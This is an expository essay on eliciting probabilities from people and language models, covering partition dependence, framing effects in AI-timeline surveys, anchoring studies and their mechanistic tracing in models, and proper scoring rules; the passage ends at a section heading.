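A question's wording can suggest how many possibilities there are, even when it doesn't list them. "How likely is it that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no. "How likely is it that the hottest day next week will be Sunday?" suggests seven. The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that answers leaned towards 1/2 for the first type of question and towards 1/7 for the second. Unpacking can't explain the difference, because both versions mention only Sunday.

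The problem matters in decision analysis, where an analyst draws up a list of outcomes and an expert assigns probabilities to them. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that these probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever categories the analyst happened to list, which they call partition dependence. They suspect that people start from the equal split, or "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. In its simplest form,

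$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,b + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where *b* and *r* are again the belief and the report, *n* is the number of categories and λ is the weight on the equal split. For a belief of 0.10 and an illustrative λ of 0.3, the report is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22 with two categories and 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13 with five.

Checking whether the reports on one list obey the probability axioms won't reveal this distortion. Over a complete list, the beliefs weighted by 1 − λ sum to 1 − λ and the *n* shares of λ/*n* sum to λ, so the reports sum to 1. A respondent who follows the formula exactly is therefore coherent within every list, but gives the same possibility different probabilities on lists of different lengths.

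If the formula is right, two lists are also enough to undo the distortion. The gap between 0.22 and 0.13 must equal λ(1/2 − 1/5), which gives λ = 0.3. Subtracting the equal-split part from either answer and dividing by 1 − λ then recovers the belief of 0.10. This works only if λ is the same for both lists and the respondent doesn't simply repeat their first answer. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, start from a linear formula of this kind and look for ways to reduce partition dependence. In such formulas, λ/*n* is the same for every question with *n* categories, so it cancels when an analyst subtracts the answer to one such question from the answer to another.

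### Asking for a probability or for a value

An elicitor can ask about an unknown number or date by fixing a value and asking for a probability ("How likely is it that the first hot-air balloon flew before 1780?") or by fixing a probability and asking for values ("Give a range of years that you are 90% sure contains the first flight"). Someone with a single coherent set of beliefs would give matching answers.

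People give ranges that are much too narrow. Their 90% intervals for general-knowledge questions often contain the right answer only about half the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and stated their confidence in the choice.

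Peter Juslin and colleagues proposed that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative, an explanation that doesn't assume vanity or stubbornness. Suppose someone guessing the population of an Italian town thinks of four comparable towns and gives the smallest and largest of their populations as a range. If all five towns are random draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, so the new town has a 1/5 chance of lying below the range and a 1/5 chance of lying above it. The range therefore contains the right answer only 60% of the time. With *n* remembered cases the figure is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so it takes 19 cases to reach 90%.

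If the same person is asked how likely it is that the town has between 20,000 and 60,000 inhabitants, they answer 75%, because three of the four towns they recall do. An estimate from four cases is noisy, but it is right on average if the cases are a random sample, because the share of such a sample that falls in a given interval has no systematic error. The range of a small sample, by contrast, is systematically narrower than the spread of the population. The same four memories can therefore produce overconfident intervals and roughly calibrated probabilities, provided the elicitor chooses the interval without knowing which towns the person will recall.

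### When will machines do everything?

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried both ways of asking in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the chance of this happening reached each one. The others saw fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability that it would happen within each.

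The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years among researchers who gave numbers of years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later dates when the question fixed the years.

The curves aren't responsible for the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any fitting:

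| Respondents chose | Median answers |
|---|---|
| The number of years | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |
| The probability | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |

So 20 years was long enough for a 50% chance in one group and only a 30% chance in the other.

Neither of the effects described above explains this well. If the researchers who chose dates had merely made their intervals too narrow, their 10% and 50% dates should be closer together than the other group's, but in both groups the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date. Partition dependence should pull reports towards 50%, because a question about whether something will happen within 20 years has two possible answers. It can't turn a belief of 50% into a report of 30%. The listed periods may have acted as anchors, but the survey didn't test that. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace,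 Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know which version is more accurate and give the two equal weight. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047.

Another group of respondents got a question about occupations. The survey defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Yet an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

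Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, it is a framing effect, but respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also had different introductions. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the one about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. The preprint also lists two possible misreadings. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may answer when machines will actually replace workers, although both questions included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

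*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, provides some unintended evidence for the last explanation. It describes the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing about the survey can read the question that way, some respondents probably did too. The list of jobs may also have lowered the judged probability of full automation, as support theory would predict, by unpacking the alternative that some occupation will still need people. An experimenter could test this by leaving out the list for randomly chosen respondents.

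The researchers also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers, assuming no acceleration, gave a median of 19 more years. This is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. The quantities aren't quite the same, though, since a single area could reach human level long before AI could do everything.

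A summary can hide these differences. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks had been reported much more widely than the date for occupations. When he pooled the two questions and took medians instead of averages, the 50% date became 2073. The choice between medians and averages matters because opinions were so far apart. For occupations in 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave answers near 0% and another gave answers near 100%, so the average was far from most people's answers. Averaging the dates would have been worse, because a few enormous answers raised the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation to 784,000 years.

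Some answers from the survey were more stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad all had medians of 5% or 10%. But because people round, medians can stay the same while many answers change. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question.

The dates reflect what researchers thought in late 2023. The 50% date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so it could easily have changed a lot again since. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The April 2026 review still treats the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey of experts.

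### The dispute over the expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of AI experts for regular forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can unload a dishwasher, though more slowly than people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

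Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey offered no scenario with less progress than "slow", which already seemed to Bouchard close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A co-author of the survey report replied, in a personal capacity, that "slow" also covered anything slower, because respondents had to consider which scenario matched best. The co-author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some panelists had said the slow scenario had already come true.

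The reply shows that the list was logically complete, but partition dependence also affects complete lists. With three categories and the illustrative λ of 0.3, someone who believes the rapid scenario has a 1% chance would report 0.007 + 0.10, or about 11%. Adding a fourth scenario in which progress stalls would lower the report to about 8%.

Another commenter, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the experts can't have found the slow scenario very demanding, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered, correctly, that nobody can measure how wording affects the answers by asking only one version of a question.

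A later objection was more damaging, because the question hadn't asked for probabilities at all. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Consider someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose it anyway. The average share they should expect is

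$$0.25 \times 90\% + 0.75 \times 10\% = 30\%$$

but the single most likely share is 10%. Either number is a reasonable answer to the question, and neither is 25%. Bouchard's own example is a volcano. If someone is asked what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, the true figure will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption is.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because it can score forecasts of them and reward accuracy. The votes will be a matter of record, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The author who replied to Bouchard defended calling the results probabilities on these grounds, but agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching". The institute later changed the report, and its announcement *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists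 to choose the rapid scenario.

This corrects the description but may not correct the data. An institute employee who had taken part as a forecaster admitted misreading the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. If other panelists did the same, the average of 23% mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

In a newer wave, the panel still decides whether AGI exists, but the question asks for a real probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, experts estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median estimate was 80%. Experts also gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all, and the median was 2050.

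The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, which makes 60% overall, so the date with even odds lies between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the medians as if they came from one person.) Comparing this result with the earlier survey's 2047 doesn't show whether opinion changed, because the new definition leaves out physical work and depends on what a panel will agree to.

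### Do models' probabilities add up?

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran the same kinds of tests on two AI systems. One was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the other was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with reasoning switched off. They used 160 short texts, each of which had to fall under exactly one of three labels. For example, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did.

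Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" summed to only 0.71. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.11 when asked whether the label was "entailment", and only 0.42 when asked whether the label was not "entailment".

Jev looks more like a human respondent. Its probabilities for a label and its negation summed to nearly 1, missing by 0.064 on average, while those for three labels summed to more than 1, as support theory predicts for people. But neither system showed the unpacking effect, which support theory also predicts, where naming the alternatives raises their probability. Both gave a lower probability to "the label is either *Y* or *Z*" than to "the label is not *X*", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. Li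 and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for Jev's high three-label sums, which is that it gives single labels too much probability on average. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, that average should be 1/3, but it was 0.380. Adding three labels together triples the excess of 0.047.

Partition dependence would also produce this excess. A yes-or-no question has two categories, so it should pull an average belief of 1/3 up towards 1/2. An average of 0.380 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28. The same λ should lower answers about two labels from 2/3 by 0.047, and Jev's were 0.043 too low, a close match. But the formula predicts the same drop for "the label is not *X*", and Jev's answers there were slightly too high. A constant λ of 0.28 would also rule out any answer above 0.86, while Jev sometimes gives 0.99. At most, something like partition dependence affects some of its answers.

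When Jev had to choose among the three labels in one question, its probabilities always summed to 1. A label's probability differed by an average of 0.091 from the one Jev gave when asked about that label separately. Dividing the separate answers by their sum did not reduce the average difference, which was then 0.096.

How the researchers measured the probability mattered as much as what they asked. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, its average for a single label was almost exactly 1/3, so the three summed to about 1.03 instead of 0.71. Its written answers still violated the negation rule by 0.122 on average, compared with 0.293 for its token probabilities, and they erred in the opposite direction, so these failures can't all reflect one underlying set of beliefs. They may also be rarer in stronger models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities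 for a claim and its negation summed almost exactly to 1.

### Full lists and top candidates

Asking for every possibility at once guarantees a complete list only if the respondent can produce one. Joshi (2026) tested this in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A model has to estimate the probability that each of its opponent's pieces is the royal one, and the game program stores the correct answer.

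Joshi compared two answer formats on the same positions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. In one, the model named a few top candidates with their probabilities and put the rest under "OTHER". In the other, it had to list every surviving piece. In the first 25 moves by either side, 90.4% of the short lists were valid, compared with 24.6% of the full lists. Most of the invalid full lists left out a surviving piece or included a captured one.

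Supplying the list of pieces solved that problem, but when the model returned a bare row of numbers, one for each piece, its answers depended on the order of the pieces. In the three positions that were informative enough to test, reordering the pieces changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the question did. Joshi then had the model write each piece's name next to its probability. This produced valid answers even more often than the format with top candidates, but after reordering, an average of 18 percentage points of probability still ended up on different pieces. Some of that shift may be ordinary variation between repeats. Joshi judged the named format too unstable and kept the one with top candidates.

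That choice also has drawbacks. If the answer omits a piece, nobody can tell whether the model assigned it a low probability or didn't consider it. The model also chooses which pieces to name, so two models may be scored on different sets of events. Joshi's main score covers only the named pieces, so it doesn't directly penalise a model for leaving out the right one, though a second score does.

"OTHER" is also the sort of vague remainder that people underestimate. It covers 13 of the 16 pieces on the board, since only three are named. A respondent who knew nothing would give it 25% by splitting the probability equally over the four lines of the answer, but 81% by splitting it equally over the pieces. Joshi's comparison of the formats checked only whether answers were valid and stable, so it can't show whether the model made this mistake.

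## How a number in the question pulls the answer

Answers tend to move towards numbers that respondents see in answer scales, example values and earlier questions. Psychologists call a number with this effect an anchor. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

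### The anchoring index

In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to compare the pull of anchors across different questions:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of about 0.49 on general-knowledge questions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses this average as the human baseline for language models.

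The index depends on how far apart the anchors are. If people estimate a building's height at 50 metres after an anchor of 20 and at 80 metres after an anchor of 120, the index is 30/100, or 0.30. If the high anchor were 5,000 metres instead and raised the second estimate to 150 metres, the gap between the estimates would grow from 30 to 100 metres, but the index would fall to 100/4,980, or 0.02. To avoid this, Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then took their anchors from the lower and upper parts of that group's answers.

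### Why people move towards the number

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too early. The best evidence for this comes from anchors that people supply themselves. When Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked Americans what year George Washington was elected president, many started from 1776 and worked upwards. They stopped sooner if they nodded while answering than if they shook their heads, perhaps because nodding made them readier to accept the number they had reached. Head movements had no such effect when the experimenter supplied the anchor, as is usual in elicitation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor.

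Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed that anchors work through selective recall. To decide whether the average German car costs more than 40,000 marks, people consider whether it might cost about that much, which brings expensive cars to mind. Those cars are still on their minds when they make their estimate. In support of this, people recognised the names of expensive makes faster after considering a high price, and the names of cheap makes faster after considering a low one. Štěpán Bahník reached the opposite conclusion in a 2021 preprint, *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*.

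A simpler possibility is that people take the anchor as a hint. Someone who hears "Is it more or less than 65%?" may reasonably assume that the questioner chose 65 for a reason. Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz found in 2013 that precise numbers pull estimates more strongly than round ones, but only when people think the number comes from someone who is trying to be informative. The wheel was supposed to rule out hints, since a random number carries no information about the United Nations. This works only if the participants trusted the wheel, which was in fact rigged.

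The anchor may also change how large other numbers on the scale seem. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who proposed this in 2012, found that people gave lower figures for the weight of a giraffe if they had first estimated the weight of a raccoon. Next to a raccoon, 1,000 pounds sounds enormous, so a smaller number seems enough for a giraffe. This distortion should be brief, and considering another number on the same scale should override it. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale before estimating any of them. Each estimate still leaned towards the anchor for that object, which is hard to explain if only the most recent number distorts the scale.

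These explanations differ in where the distortion occurs. Hints and selective recall change the belief *b*, which the respondent may then report faithfully. A distorted scale changes only *f*, the step from belief to report. An elicitor could therefore get around a distorted scale by asking the question in another unit, but this won't help if the belief itself has changed.

### What large replications found

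In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects were larger than in the original study. But the anchors were just much too low or much too high, and participants did not see them come from a random source such as a wheel, so these results fit the hint explanation as well as they fit the others.

A number that people merely see has much less effect, if any. Clayton Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected their own region to account for a larger share of a smartphone's sales when its model name was "P97" than when it was "P17". The second Many Labs project repeated the test with several thousand people in 2018 and found almost no difference. A commenter on the forum post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* recommends distinguishing such incidental anchors from transparently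 random ones like the wheel. The distinction matters because people in the wheel experiment had to compare the random number with the quantity before estimating it, while nobody has to think about the 97 in a phone's name.

### Anchors that elicitors supply

Most elicitation protocols contain numbers that could act as anchors. The ten known probabilities in the extinction survey, for example, may have anchored respondents as well as informed them. A slider's starting position can also act as an anchor, unless the designer hides the handle until the first click. If a slider starts at 50 and many answers end up near there, the starting point may have pulled them towards it, or some people may not have bothered to move the handle. Randomizing the starting point would show how much it affects answers, but wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

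When a questionnaire asks for several points of a distribution, the first answer can anchor the rest. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people's 90% ranges are too narrow because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. If so, asking for the best guess first should make the ranges even narrower. But in 1991, Richard Block and David Harper found that people who wrote down a best guess first gave better calibrated ranges. This counts against the anchoring explanation, and the small-sample account from the previous section explains it at least as well.

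Earlier scores have an effect when language models grade other systems' work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that they compromise the independence of the models' evaluations. A judge can have a good reason to take an earlier score into account, since it is evidence about the quality of the work. The harm comes when the elicitor treats the scores as independent. Suppose two judges' own impressions each have variance σ², and the second judge reports the average of the first score and their own impression. The mean of the two scores then gives three quarters of the weight to the first judge, and its variance is

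$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2\sigma^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2\sigma^2 = 0.625\,\sigma^2$$

instead of the 0.5σ² that two independent scores would give. The same arithmetic applies to forecasters who see each other's figures before answering, and judges of AI debates face a similar problem when one side mentions a number.

An anchor can also make a respondent look more accurate than it is. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models on 123 four-sentence passages, each with three to seven known language errors, and found that a number in the prompt shifted how many errors the models reported. If a prompt correctly says there are five errors, a model that reports five gets a perfect score for counting, even if it has marked the wrong words.

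### How to measure anchoring in a model

Experiments on people usually compare two groups, because a person who has seen the low anchor can't be made to forget it. With a language model, an experimenter can ask the same question in a new conversation for each anchor and calculate an anchoring index for every question.

Jhang did this with 50 factual questions in the preregistered experiment of November 2026. The anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. For a true value of 120, they would be 180 and 80. Since the anchors lie at equal ratios from the truth, Jhang used logarithms in the index:

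$$\text{index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

If a model answers 130 after an anchor of 180 and 110 after an anchor of 80, the index is ln(130/110)/ln(180/80), or about 0.21. In one version of each prompt, the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in another the same number came from a "reliable reference source". A respondent who uses anchors only as hints should ignore the number when it is random and may follow it when it comes from the reference source.

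Token probabilities can reveal a pull too weak to change the answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, computed the probability of each answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the 101 probabilities to sum to 1, and calculated the average answer

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

after a low and a high anchor. Suppose a model gives 30% a probability of 0.7 and 50% a probability of 0.3 after the low anchor, and 0.6 and 0.4 after the high one. Its most likely answer is 30% both times, but *E* rises from 36 to 38. With anchors of 10 and 65, that is an index of 2/55, or about 0.04.

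Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and found mostly positive shifts that varied a lot in size. Valencia-Clavijo used the original United Nations question only as a check and left it out of the ranking, because the models may have read about the experiment in training. The paper's significance tests deserve little weight because they treat the 101 answers as separate observations, although all of them come from the same two prompts. Valencia-Clavijo accepts that the results are not independent evidence.

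### Do stronger models resist?

Jhang's results seem to show a large difference between strong and weak models. Two frontier configurations, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had small average indices for random anchors. Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, had an index of about 0.95. Since the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, its estimates were typically about 2.15 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one, so it came close to repeating a random number. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between the two estimates.

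A model's response also depends on how many answers it has to give. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3's index fell to 0.338 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.197. All of these averages are descriptive, and the confirmatory tests did not include Qwen3.

A bigger problem is that the strong models may already have learned the answers. Someone who knows that a week has seven days won't change their answer because of a number on a wheel of fortune. Jhang screened for this in advance and dropped the planned anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, because these models could already answer too many of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed in the confirmatory tests and showed no detectable effect of random anchors, but this doesn't prove that there was none.

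A small model of rational hint-taking shows how much knowledge matters. Suppose a respondent's own knowledge suggests the value *k*, with error variance σ²ₖ, and they treat the anchor *a* as an independent hint with error variance σ²ₐ. If both errors are normally distributed, the best estimate is

$$r = (1 - w)\,k + w\,a, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

Moving the anchor from a low to a high value moves *r* by *w* times the distance, so the anchoring index is exactly *w*. It is 0 for someone who knows the answer and close to 1 for someone who knows nothing, and neither has made a mistake. But a random number carries no information about the answer, so σ²ₐ is infinite and *w* should be 0 for anyone with some knowledge. To reveal a mistake, a test therefore needs a respondent with partial knowledge and an obviously random anchor. Because the prompt stated where the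 numbers came from, Qwen3's index of 0.95 shows a serious mistake if it knew anything about the questions.

Bose's results seem to match the two extremes of this formula. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0.000. On questions about invented commodities, where it could know nothing, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01. Bose acknowledges that returning the anchor may be sensible when it is the only information available. People usually fall between these extremes. Bose had not yet tried questions on which the model had partial knowledge. So one model's index can be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on the question, and ranking models by their average index may largely rank them by how many of the answers they know.

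A model's susceptibility to anchors also seems to depend on how confident it is, not just on whether it is right. In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This fits the formula if σ²ₖ stands for the model's own uncertainty instead of its actual error. This is a problem for belief elicitation, because people most want probabilities for questions that nobody can answer with confidence.

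Several studies nevertheless find less anchoring in reasoning models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared eleven models and found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami, Huang and colleagues instructed models playing sellers to use anchors in price negotiations, and found that reasoning models were less prone to the effect. They suggest that long reasoning protects these models. But reasoning models also differ from others in training and often in knowledge, so comparing the two types can't show whether the reasoning is responsible.

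*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested the idea more directly by varying how much the same models reasoned. More reasoning did not reduce anchoring, though five questions are too few to show that it never helps. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions, but by an average of only 0.015 on the paper's scale. With so few questions, that result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Anchoring was also the only bias in the study that moved the models in the same direction as people.

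Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found persistent anchoring in the stronger models, which were strong by the standards of 2024. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor removed it. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing task. The other models gave the same price in all 20 runs under both conditions. But 20 identical answers to one question are hardly more informative than one answer, and a different product might have produced a different result.

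The studies in which models resist anchors and those in which the effect persists therefore differ in their questions as well as their models. AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) should make comparison easier, because it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests different ways of putting them in the prompt. A model that follows only the plausible anchors could be using them sensibly, but there is no sensible reason to follow an irrelevant one.

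### Tracing the pull inside the network

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that are responsible for anchoring. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the correct answer and both anchors. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that had produced one of the anchors. In a control prompt, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number.

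All four models moved towards the anchors. Adding the shifts in both directions gives a rough equivalent of the anchoring index, because the options spanned the distance between the anchors. The sum is 0.34 for the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions and 0.25 for the original version. For the corresponding versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 0.09 and 0.08.

The number of options mattered too. The instruction-trained Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options. An experimenter who used only two options might have concluded that this model was immune to anchoring.

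To trace the effect, the researchers used the score

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor option})$$

where the logit is the raw score from which the model computes an option's probability. An anchor lowers *m* by making its own option more competitive. They treated the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between its components, and estimated how much each edge contributed to the drop. They then kept only the top-ranked edges as they were under the control prompt and gave everything else its values from the anchored prompt. If *m* returned to its control value, the chosen edges carried the effect.

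Ranking connections worked much better than ranking whole components. The methods were scored on how much of the drop a small part of the network recovers, averaged over parts of different sizes. The best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the methods for components scored 0.36 to 0.71. So anchoring in these models seems to depend more on particular routes through the network than on a few "biased" components.

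Low and high anchors affected answers through much the same routes. About two thirds of the top 5% of edges for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Edges selected with one kind of anchor also recovered most of the effect of the other.

The routes were less stable across versions of a model. In the original Qwen, its own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors, but the top 5% from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. The routes also lay mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, but earlier in Llama. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* had located the effect in early layers, which evidently doesn't hold for every model.

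The format may have made the effect look simpler than it is. Because the anchor was among the options, a general tendency to choose a number already in the prompt would also lower *m*. Owusu and colleagues checked whether *m* tracks the shift in the model's average answer and found correlations ranging from 0.75 down to only 0.18. They also caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended questions.

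### The same symptom, possibly different causes

If even Qwen and Llama process anchors in different places, similar answers from people and models are weak evidence of a common cause. The explanations proposed for people can still be tested on models one at a time. If anchoring came from insufficient adjustment, more deliberation should reduce it, but in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* it didn't. Selective recall can't explain the anchoring Bose found with invented commodities, since the model had nothing to recall about them. The model may have taken the anchor as a hint about the answer, but that wouldn't explain why Qwen3's answers moved toward numbers from a random-number generator.

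Models could also be imitating the participants in experiments described in their training data. Bose tested one version of this idea by telling gpt-oss-120B that it was taking part in a study of anchoring. Its index rose only from 0.95 to 1.01 on invented quantities and stayed at zero on known facts. The anchoring evidently did not depend on telling the model about the experiment, though the model might have recognised the set-up anyway.

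An index near 1 looks more like copying than like the partial pull found in people. A model trained to continue text may have learned that numbers in a question usually belong in the answer, and may apply that habit even when told otherwise. This conjecture could be tested with a method from Strack and Mussweiler, who asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than some number of metres. The number had less effect on later estimates of the gate's width than of its height. Selective recall explains this, because evidence that the gate is tall is little help in estimating its width. A model that merely copies numbers should be pulled about equally in both cases.

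## Paying people for accurate probabilities

People who answer an ordinary survey earn the same amount whatever number they write. Economists usually prefer to pay for accuracy, so that respondents have a reason to think about the question and report what they conclude. Payment can do little to correct a belief that an anchor or a list of categories has already changed. It is mainly meant to make people report what they believe, but in some experiments it has made their reports match their beliefs less closely.

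### The quadratic rule

Some obvious payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an elicitor pays a respondent *q* dollars if an event happens and 1 − *q* dollars if it doesn't, where *q* is the probability the respondent reports. A respondent who believes the event has a probability of 0.8 expects to receive 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q* dollars. This is largest when *q* = 1, so they maximize their expected payment by claiming to be certain.

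A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when *q* = *p*. The idea of scoring forecasts comes from meteorology, where, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), Brier first suggested it in 1950. The quadratic rule, a version of his score, pays 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. The expected payment is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)(1-q^2) = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

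The respondent controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise. The respondent therefore does best by reporting their true belief, whatever it is, and the elicitor can set the payment without knowing that belief.

The logarithmic rule pays ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, usually on top of a fixed sum. The expected payment has slope *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*, so this rule is proper too. The two rules differ most near the ends of the scale. Suppose one person believes 1% and reports one in a million, and another believes one in a million and reports 1%. The quadratic rule costs each of them 0.0001 on average. The logarithmic rule costs the first person 0.082 and the second 0.010, so understating the risk here costs about eight times as much as overstating it. Someone who reports 0 for an event that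 then happens loses an infinite amount, which makes the rule awkward to use with real money.

### Caution, other stakes and tiny penalties

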